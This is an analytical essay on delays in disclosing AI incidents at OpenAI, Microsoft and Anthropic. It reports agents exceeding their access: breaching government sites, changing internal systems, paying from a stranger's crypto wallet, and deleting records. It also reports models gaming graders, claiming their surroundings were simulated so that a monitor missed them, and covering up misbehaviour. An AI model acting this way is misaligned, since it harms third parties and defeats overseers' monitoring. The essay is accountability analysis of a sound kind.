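In mid-May OpenAI's agents began posting on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to exchange messages and made more than 15,000 edits. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that unnamed employees had told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

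IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that six independent investigators found ten other websites, including a university's link-shortening tool, where OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another. The agents' activity there was closer to spam, and they had not hacked the sites.

On 16 September OpenAI published its first six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains the rules it had promised after the wiki story. By 16 October its disclosure page listed 19 cases. Forlini found that the earliest was from January and most were from May or June.

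The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, an agent got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another agent, which was looking up public data, then accessed and changed internal systems. OpenAI rated both cases "critical". On 26 June a third agent found the details of somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet in public view and made a payment from it to finish a task. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

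OpenAI did not name the government whose hospital data its agent took, and did not immediately answer when Fortune asked. Readers of the report therefore know that a break-in happened but cannot check whether the victim was told promptly. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, includes two incidents that companies shared on condition of anonymity, so the public cannot even tell whose agents were responsible.

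Of the incidents on METR's list that came from public documents, 21 were from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that searches its logs and publishes the results will appear on such lists more often than one that does neither, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents behave seven times worse than OpenAI's. The same caution applies to OpenAI's 19 cases.

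### Time unnoticed and time unreported

Four of these disclosures have dates good enough to separate the time before the developer noticed from the time before it told the public.

| Case | Happened | Developer noticed | Public told | Unnoticed for | Known but unpublished for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 23 July | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks (the earliest) | 1 week |
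| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | 6 to 8 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Nearly 8 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October | 10 to 14 weeks | 2 to 6 weeks |

In every row, the incident went unnoticed for longer than the developer kept it secret. The difference between the two periods is smallest for Medicare, the case that drew the most anger, and largest for Anthropic's fourth incident.

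How hard the incidents were to find had little to do with how long they went unnoticed. The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs since April, and the company found suspicious transcripts on the first day it looked. OpenAI's review found the Medicare break-in about three weeks after the Hugging Face announcement. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests as they ran would have revealed the problem sooner. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for success), which suggests that it had not monitored all of this before.

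Developers can miss problems even when they check for them. When Anthropic later ran one of its log monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In OpenAI's hospital data case, an automated grader similarly marked some of the agent's answers as correct.

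Slow detection may also make the behaviour more common. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, argued in a September essay that OpenAI's agents had probably earned rewards for cheating in earlier training. "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway," he wrote, and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time. If he is right, misconduct that goes unnoticed for months during training can affect how later models behave.

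One sign of improvement is that the most recent of OpenAI's 19 cases became public within ten days. In that case, on 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation. But this case was easier to publish than the others, since there is no sign that the grader broke into anyone else's system.

### What brought the cases out

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected Claude's activity, and Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. The Australian government then decided when to tell the public, and it announced the breach before OpenAI did.

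Anthropic presented its first three incidents as the result of "a proactive review". The review was proactive in that nobody forced the company to look, but by the company's own account, OpenAI's announcement prompted it. OpenAI's review of its older logs also followed the Hugging Face incident. Without that break-in, incidents from January and April might still be undiscovered. The fourth Claude incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing to hand its transcripts to METR, before METR had examined any of them.

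Outside researchers and a news agency exposed the wiki case. Their reports also seem to have prompted OpenAI's disclosure framework, which the company promised the day after the researchers published and delivered eleven days later. Outsiders therefore seem to have contributed even to the disclosure of the 19 cases that OpenAI published on its own website.

Testers who run their own experiments have a further advantage, because they hold the logs and do not have to wait for a developer to search its records. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI has described 19 events that the institute identified in cybersecurity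 tests, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These events are separate from the 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page.

### The companies' reasons for waiting

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the Australian agencies a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, the company apologised for the intrusions and for its response to them.

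OpenAI's original reason for waiting was weak because it didn't distinguish between telling the public and telling the victim. Delaying a public announcement can protect a victim whose system is still open to attack, but the system stays open if the victim isn't told either. Services Australia confirmed the hole on 15 September, so it was still there more than a month after OpenAI had recorded it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. To start repairs, the agency needed only the address of the affected page and a description of what the model had done there, not a finished investigation.

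A company can explain an incident more accurately if it waits before doing so, as Anthropic's experience shows. In July it said that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend), because Claude had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September. Researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence became unmistakable. Anthropic now concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence to suit its task. It regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" and said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

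Anthropic wrote in July that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

An early disclosure may therefore be wrong, and in this case the mistake made the company look better. That risk is a reason to treat a developer's first explanation as provisional and to let outsiders examine the transcripts, as Anthropic has agreed to let METR do. It hardly justifies delaying disclosure, because the facts the victims most needed were available within days.

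Anthropic released a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack but said it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations involved. Outsiders lost relatively little as a result, because Anthropic had already told the public what happened.

OpenAI said it kept quiet about the wiki because the misbehaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Reuters had reported a less flattering explanation, that the company kept quiet while under pressure over Hugging Face. Both could be true. But the similarity was a reason to disclose. Nolan pointed out that the wiki episode closely paralleled the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and outsiders who knew of both would have had better grounds to think the problem was recurring. A developer that reports only new kinds of misbehaviour also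 prevents outsiders from counting how often the old kinds happen. OpenAI's executives had decided for themselves that the public did not need to know, as they had with the theft of 2023.

### Australia's response

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and told Altman directly that he was disappointed. He called the incident "obviously unacceptable" but said the government's network had not been compromised more broadly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

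Albanese's government said at the outset that three systems besides the Medicare portal might be affected. Five days later, OpenAI named four agencies whose websites its models had accessed in June and set up an Australian taskforce on AI and cyber risk, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The company conceded there that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that it also conceded that its initial responses "fell short".

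The government formed its own taskforce and had its agencies carry out a rapid review. The breach also strengthened its case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it wants to introduce in 2027. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released the emails and text messages about the breach at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Much of the detail about the government's own delays comes from these messages.

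If the new law requires developers to notify victims within a few days of finding a break-in, it should shorten delays like the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and Services Australia did not. It would not shorten delays like the 54 days before OpenAI knew, unless it also required developers to check what their agents had been doing.

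## Where did the information stop, and what released it?

The disclosure delays in these episodes range from a week to about eighteen months. In the table, a question mark follows each uncertain date.

| Episode | Internal knowledge | First public trace | Public recognition | Company confirmation | Delay | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney's insults | 23 November 2022 (?) | 23 November 2022 | 20 February 2023 | Late February 2023 | 89 days | An outsider found a public complaint |
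| GPT-4 test without approval | December 2022 or earlier (?) | 4 June 2024 | 4 June 2024 | June to August 2024 (?) | About 18 months | A named former employee |
| Forum theft | April 2023 or earlier (?) | 4 July 2024, perhaps 4 June (?) | 4 July 2024 | 4 July 2024 | About 15 months | Two unnamed people |
| Copilot Designer | 1 December 2023 | 14 December 2023 | 6 March 2024 | No clear admission | About 3 months (96 days) | A named employee's letters |
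| Hugging Face break-in | Early July 2026 (?) | 21 July 2026 (?) | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Under 3 weeks | OpenAI's announcement |
| Claude's first three break-ins | 23 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 (?) | 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 7 days | Anthropic's announcement |
| Wiki posts by OpenAI's agents | Some weeks before September 2026 (?) | Mid-May 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 5 September 2026 | Weeks | Outside researchers |
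| Medicare portal | 12 August 2026 or earlier (?) | 24 September 2026 | 24 September 2026 | By 28 September 2026 | 43 days | OpenAI told the victim, and Australia's prime minister told the public |

Sydney's 89 days run from Deepa Gupta's complaint to Ben Schmidt's post (7 days in November, 31 in December, 31 in January and 20 in February). This count assumes Microsoft knew as soon as the complaint appeared on its forum, although the only known reader there was a support agent who didn't recognise the product. Copilot Designer's total is 96 days (30 in December, 31 in January, 29 in February and 6 in March), or 60 if GeekWire's article of 30 January counts as public recognition.

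The two longest delays have less precise starting dates. An employee asked Tasha McCauley about India in December 2022, seventeen to eighteen months before the New York Times article of 4 June 2024. OpenAI's executives told their staff about the forum theft in April 2023, fourteen to fifteen months before 4 July 2024. Somebody knew earlier in both cases, so the actual delays were longer.

Of the four delays from 2022 to 2024, those for Sydney and Copilot Designer lasted about three months each, and the other two lasted more than a year. The average is almost ten months, which isn't close to any of them.

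### Five places where it got stuck

Gupta's complaint was public from the start, but it had to reach someone who knew what Sydney was and could act on it. A whistleblower protection law would have made no difference, but assigning a Microsoft employee to read odd complaints from the Indian trial might have helped.

News of the unreviewed GPT-4 test stopped just below OpenAI's directors. They could find things out when they knew what to ask for, but they could not request the paperwork for a test they had never heard of. When Helen Toner requested the paperwork for the GPT-4 features that Sam Altman had called approved, she found that two had not been approved. One let customers fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job), and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. In 2023 Mira Murati checked Altman's claim about GPT-4 Turbo by asking Jason Kwon, then the general counsel.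 According to a memo that Ilya Sutskever wrote for fellow directors, Kwon replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

The news also went no further after it reached McCauley. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it followed legal advice and said only that he had not been consistently candid. One sentence about the test in India would have made it public more than six months sooner, but would also have started a quarrel with Microsoft at a very bad time for the directors.

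News of the forum theft reached OpenAI's staff and board but went no further. No notification law covered the theft, so OpenAI had no legal deadline for disclosing it. The executives could decide privately whether to disclose it and had no reason to revisit that decision.

Shane Jones published his warning about DALL-E 3, then deleted it because Microsoft's lawyers told him to. An instruction like that works only as long as the employee complies. This one may even have backfired, because GeekWire headlined the claim that Microsoft had thwarted him, which is easier to follow than a technical bypass nobody could describe.

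Frank Shaw's denial appeared in the same article that revealed the Indian test, so it delayed people's belief in the news but not the news itself. The NZ Herald's copy still includes the denial, along with Shaw's statement that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023. In the revised text, which The Lowdown Blog (2024) reproduced, he "initially denied" the claims. Newspapers that buy an article on the day it appears don't always pick up later corrections, so a false denial can stay in print after it has been withdrawn.

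### The WilmerHale review

The directors who lost their seats after Altman's return had agreed to leave only if the allegations against him were investigated. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale, and two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, controlled the review. In March 2024 the company announced that it had cleared Altman. It published about 800 words, which acknowledged a breakdown in trust.

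People involved in the review later told reporters that WilmerHale had never written a report. The firm gave its findings to Taylor and Summers orally. One person close to the inquiry attributed this partly to advice from the two directors' personal lawyers.

Taylor called the review thorough and independent and said the oral briefings had made a formal report unnecessary. Some of the lawyers who worked on the review also defended it. But six people close to the inquiry thought it seemed designed to limit transparency, and one employee complained that the investigators cared about the days around the dismissal and not about Altman's record. If that employee was right, the Indian test may never have come up.

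A written report might also have stayed private, as many do. The public got a thirteen-page summary of the outside investigation that Uber's board commissioned in 2017, but Uber was in the middle of a public scandal. The bigger loss is a record that could be used years later, when a new director could ask to read it, a court could order the company to produce it, or an employee could leak it. People at OpenAI disagree about who heard the oral version. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefing, but a person with direct knowledge flatly contradicted him.

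### What leaving OpenAI could cost

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that employees who broke the promise could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Refusing to sign carried the same risk. Daniel Kokotajlo understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his equity within 60 days if he did not sign.

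Jacob Hilton had left about a year earlier. He wrote that he signed the agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", and that it also forbade him to disclose it, which helps explain why Vox's report was news to so many people. Hilton was also one of the OpenAI researchers who knew that the company had ignored the Indian test. For his first year outside OpenAI, he could not have complained about that in public without putting his shares at risk.

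Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that it should never have been in any document. Even if all of that was true, the threat was no less effective, because a person deciding whether to sign could not know that the company wouldn't carry it out.

The agreements may have kept information from regulators as well. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI told senators that month that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for everyone, that its handbook now allowed reports to any government agency, and that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received and how many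 had reached the board. They were right to ask, because Microsoft also had internal channels when Jones was trying to reach someone there.

By 23 May 2024 OpenAI was releasing former employees from the agreements. Within the next 50 days, newspapers reported the unreviewed test in India, the forum theft and the rushed testing of another model, GPT-4o. The agreements had probably held some of this information back, but Kokotajlo, who disclosed the Indian test, had never signed one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a security incident in June, had not signed either, and had given up equity worth close to a million dollars as a result. Reporters were also paying more attention to OpenAI after Jan Leike and Sutskever resigned in mid-May. And the agreements never bound anyone at Microsoft, where people had known about the Indian test from the start.

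### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, the day the Indian test became public, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hilton and Kokotajlo signed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are too narrow because they cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks from AI are not yet regulated. The episodes fit this argument fairly well. OpenAI probably broke no notification law by keeping quiet about the forum theft, and the review that Microsoft skipped in India was a voluntary commitment by the two companies.

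The signatories asked companies for four commitments: to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only current employee to sign by name, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about but thought the right to warn was important.

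Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, accepted the spirit of the letter but thought the fourth commitment was "obviously crazy". He wrote that it would let safety staff publish confidential material on their own judgement, and that some of that material could be dangerous. He also worried that it would damage trust. AI companies had let their employees talk freely in public about catastrophic risks as long as they did not leak, and he thought leaders might become less tolerant. He would have preferred protection for discussions of risk that contained no confidential material. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was much more sympathetic to the signatories, agreed that the fourth commitment was a lot to ask.

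Achiam's objection is strong for secret techniques but much weaker for the problems in the table. His narrower protection would not have covered the missing safety approval or the forum theft, because both facts were confidential. Yet an employee could have disclosed either in two sentences without helping anyone build or steal a model. A rule that protected the disclosure of incidents and skipped procedures, but not technical details, would have addressed most of his concern.

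### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI has dropped the exit agreements, but it can still dismiss staff. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

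OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company cited a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

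Korbak does make that link. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the executive had given Wang access for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. They said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The three denied being the source of an article in The Information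 about OpenAI's Astra model. They also said that rumours blamed them for sharing a board-level memo that nobody at the company had ever raised with them.

The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Wang accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen. Korbak and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. An honest employee could have broken a rule in those conditions, but they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear, unless the company means some other policy. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees. Until it names the rules they broke, outsiders have three detailed accounts and a general accusation from the company, all from parties with an obvious interest in the dispute.

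Something similar happened in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo reported the allegation in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* but could not establish what either man was supposed to have leaked.

The 2026 dismissals did not delay news of the Hugging Face incident, because METR had already published its report in late August, but they could affect the disclosure of later problems. An employee who has to brief an outside auditor now has a reason to say less, whether or not OpenAI treated Korbak fairly. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it. They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would help OpenAI even if it is right about the misconduct, because written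 rules would make future breaches easier to prove.

### WizardLM-2 and GPT-4o

Two episodes from the spring of 2024 came out faster than the Indian test, although they too involved a missed or hurried safety check.

In April, a Microsoft research group in Beijing published a language model, WizardLM-2, for anyone to download, and removed it within hours. The researchers said on Twitter that they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which quotes The Information. A Microsoft employee said that the Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. If so, the rule had become broader than the one Microsoft described to the British government in 2023, which required a review only for models above a capability threshold.

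Microsoft admitted one missing safety check the same day but denied another about eighteen months after it happened. The Beijing group may have been more candid, but it also had to explain why the model had disappeared, because it had announced the model in a blog post and people were downloading it. In India, Microsoft could end a small trial without any user noticing. Although the Beijing group's admission was quick, the withdrawal was incomplete, and one Slashdot reader posted a link to a copy of WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face.

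OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The launch was the first big test of the company's new procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and the testers squeezed the work into one week. The Washington Post reported this on 12 July, 60 days after the launch, in an article also carried by the Sun Journal. It cited three anonymous sources who feared retaliation. One said that OpenAI had invited people to the launch party before testing began, and that "we basically failed at the process".

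OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners". A member of the testing team, also unnamed, said that a week had been enough to finish the tests, and that OpenAI had planned to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. The team had also done practice runs and warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time. Still, he conceded that this was "just not the best way to do it".

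That defence is fairly good, because OpenAI completed the procedure and had a sensible fallback, which makes the GPT-4o case much milder than a missing approval. But users could not have learned from the finished product how long the testers had, and the public would probably still not know without the three unnamed people.

### What went with a short delay?

The faults that outsiders could see (Sydney's insults, Copilot Designer's pictures and the wiki posts) all became widely known within about three months. Hidden problems took between a few hours and eighteen months, so visibility cannot fully explain how quickly a problem became known.

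Among the hidden problems, those disclosed quickly also required the company to do something that outsiders would notice. Microsoft's researchers had to take down a model that people were using. OpenAI and Anthropic had to deal with organisations whose computers their agents had entered, and after that the companies no longer controlled when the news got out. The forum theft and the Indian test required no such step, and they took longest to become public. The GPT-4o problem required none either and became public in two months, but by then reporters were already asking OpenAI's staff about safety.

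How quickly a problem becomes public seems to depend less on whether the witness is named than on when the witness speaks up. Jones and Kokotajlo both spoke under their own names. Jones began complaining within days, and the problem he reported came out in about three months. Kokotajlo spoke only after he had left the company, and the problem he described took about eighteen months to come out.

These patterns rest on very few cases, most of them from two companies. Of the four episodes from 2022 to 2024, the two involving faults that users could see had the shortest delays. If visibility made no difference, this would still happen one time in six, because each of the six possible pairs would be equally likely to come out first. With so few cases, anyone who tries enough features will also find one that fits.

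The shorter delays of 2026 are even harder to interpret. Companies may have become more open, or the Hugging Face break-in may have led them to spend a few months searching for problems and publishing them. Or the problems from 2026 with long delays may not be public yet. If someone at an AI company first noticed a problem in June 2026 and it takes eighteen months to come out, it will not appear in any table until December 2027.

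## Would a more serious danger sign stay hidden as long?

The delays in these episodes matter mainly for what they suggest about the next one. A pessimist would argue as follows:

1. People inside the companies knew about the problems.
2. The companies did not tell the public.
3. Outsiders found out months or years later, often by chance.
4. A graver danger sign would meet the same obstacles.
5. So outsiders would probably hear of a graver sign months or years late.

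A more serious sign might be evidence that a model is sabotaging its developer's monitoring tools, or that AI is speeding up its own development faster than anyone can check the results.

### What the record supports

Someone inside the company knew about the problem each time, partly because of how these cases were selected. A problem that outsiders found first would not count as a late disclosure. The person who knew often could not act on it, like the support agent who answered Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney. Most of the agent break-ins of 2026 went unnoticed at OpenAI and Anthropic for weeks or months.

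This ignorance makes the pessimist's conclusion more likely, because a company can't disclose a danger sign it hasn't noticed. A model might also hide the evidence. According to *Updates*, the evaluation group METR's list of its publications, METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up their misbehaviour. One METR employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it patched the ones affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this. A model that exploited such a vulnerability could do a lot of damage before the company noticed, which is when the disclosure delay begins.

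The claim that the companies did not tell the public is accurate for the GPT-4 test in India and the forum theft, but the developers themselves announced the break-in at Hugging Face and the first three Claude incidents within weeks. For Sydney, the claim suggests a decision not to tell the public, which Microsoft may never have made.

Chance played a smaller part than the argument implies. Ben Schmidt found Gupta's thread by chance, and Tasha McCauley heard about India only because an employee took her aside. But Daniel Kokotajlo and Shane Jones chose to speak, at some risk to themselves. The public was lucky mainly that someone with the information was willing to take that risk.

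### Would graver news come out faster?

An optimist can reply that the known cases were minor. Rosie Campbell, who complained about the missing review in India, testified that the model posed no great risk. An employee who keeps quiet about a skipped approval might not keep quiet about a model that was trying to escape its developer's control, and many safety researchers took their jobs because they feared exactly that. The break-ins of 2026 give this argument some support, since they were more serious than the skipped review and came out much sooner. However, the break-ins had victims whom the developers needed to contact, while a model that misbehaves only inside its developer's network may have none.

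People may not recognise a grave sign when they see one. The company usually makes the first judgement, and OpenAI's executives decided without consulting the FBI that the forum theft did not threaten national security. According to Hetzner, Helen Toner recalled that Sam Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" for the matters that worried directors. The directors lost confidence in him only after years of such explanations. A grave sign may well start as an odd log entry or a disputed graph, for which an innocuous explanation is easy to find and might even be right.

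The closest thing to a real test came from Anthropic in 2026. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, compared with the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two times.

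METR read both versions. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders therefore learned about the doubts in the private report about two to three months late.

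Both sides can cite this case. Anthropic understated a serious finding, but it didn't hide the acceleration, and it let METR examine it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that anyone found METR's conclusions surprising, because people with inside information had long said publicly that the situation was grim.

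News of rapid AI progress can be alarming, but it can also attract investors and customers. Evidence that a model had sabotaged its developer's safeguards would attract neither, and it could stop a launch or lead regulators to intervene. A company has more to lose by revealing a more serious discovery of this kind.

A more serious danger sign would probably become public sooner than the Indian test did if it harmed people outside the company or if hundreds of employees saw it. If a small team saw something ambiguous and the company stood to lose by reporting it, a delay of several months would not be surprising.

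Some of that delay might be legitimate. Checking an ambiguous result takes time, a false alarm would make people less likely to believe the next one, and a company may need to repair a security hole before disclosing it. But the company could still warn a regulator in confidence while it investigates.

### The case against self-regulation

In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, which had a nonprofit board with the power to dismiss its chief executive. They had served on that board and watched the arrangement fail, and they concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant, had similarly argued in The New York Times in 2023 that it was hopeless to expect companies in general to make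 great financial sacrifices that the law did not require.

Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute they were describing, and one company is a small basis for a claim about all AI companies. Whether OpenAI was the most favourable case is also debatable, since its staff held valuable equity and most of them threatened to leave when the board used its power. The disclosure record supports a narrower version of their claim, that OpenAI did not reveal the forum theft when no law or injured party forced it to.

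Gupta's complaint, however, seems to have stalled because nobody recognised the product, a mistake that a company with no commercial motive could also make. Toner's proposals would help with both this kind of failure and the kind driven by profit. OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies* reports that she recommended outside audits of AI companies and an incident-reporting system like the one used after plane crashes.

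Sceptics fairly complained that the evidence available at the time was weak. Platformer wrote in June 2024 that the charges from OpenAI's whistleblowers felt "so thin", though it acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might be why. It said that readers would see in the open letter whatever they already believed about AI safety, and that signatories of such letters should connect their fears to actual products and decisions.

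Kokotajlo had done that when he described the test in India, and his claim held up once Microsoft withdrew its denial. But his complaint was modest. It concerned a small trial of a model that turned out not to be very dangerous, so "thin" is still a defensible description of how serious the complaint was.

The denial greatly weakened a true allegation on the day when most people were paying attention. This is worrying because a denial could do the same to a more serious warning.

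### The problems still missing from the record

These cases include only problems that have already come out, so they don't show that AI companies can't keep secrets for long. The sample leaves out the problems that take longest to emerge, which makes the average delay look too short. This is called right truncation.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that problems arise evenly over 48 months and that all of them surface eventually, after delays that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 months. A hidden problem then has the same chance of surfacing in the next month however long it has been hidden. At the end of the 48 months, a researcher collects every problem that has surfaced.

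A problem that arose *u* months before the end has surfaced with probability 1 − e^(−u/15). That is 91 per cent for a problem three years old, but only 33 per cent for one that is six months old. Averaging over the whole period gives

share surfaced = 1 − (15/48)(1 − e^(−48/15)) ≈ 0.70.

The researcher sees about 70 per cent of the problems. The average delay for these is about 9.5 months, compared with 15 months for all the problems, because the missing 30 per cent include most of the long delays.

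The bias is worse for recent problems. Of those that arose in the last twelve months of the example, only 31 per cent have surfaced, after an average of 3.5 months. A researcher who compared this delay with the delay for older problems would conclude that companies had become much more open, although nothing had changed. The same bias could partly explain the short delays of 2026.

If a fifth of the problems in the example stayed secret for ever, the share the researcher sees would fall to 56 per cent. The average delay among those would still be 9.5 months, so the researcher could not tell from the visible delays that the others existed.

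The size of the bias depends on these assumptions. If every secret came out within eighteen months, for instance, only problems from the last eighteen months could be missing from the record. The four episodes from 2022 to 2024 have an average delay of almost ten months, which is close to the figure in the example only by coincidence. Four cases are far too few to estimate the true average.

### How far AI moves during a delay

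An accurate warning may still arrive too late to be useful. One way to measure how much models improve during a delay is the task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 15-month delay would span slightly more than four doublings, and the horizon would grow by a factor of about 18.

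| If a delay as long as this one began now | Length | Growth in the task horizon before the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 43 days | 1.3 times |
| Copilot Designer | 96 days | 1.8 times |
| Forum theft | About 15 months | 18 times |
| GPT-4 test in India | About 18 months | 32 times |

The best public models can now do some tasks that take a person 27 hours. If someone found a dangerous flaw in one of these models today and the public heard about it 15 months later, the best models by then might do tasks that take a person about twelve working weeks, and the flawed model would probably be out of use. The public could still learn something about how the company handles flaws, since a habit of skipping reviews can outlast many models. But the public would have lost the chance to object before the company built the model's successors.

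The factor of 18 is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the factor between 14 and 25. The horizons were less certain, but an error that changed them all by the same proportion would not affect how fast they grow.

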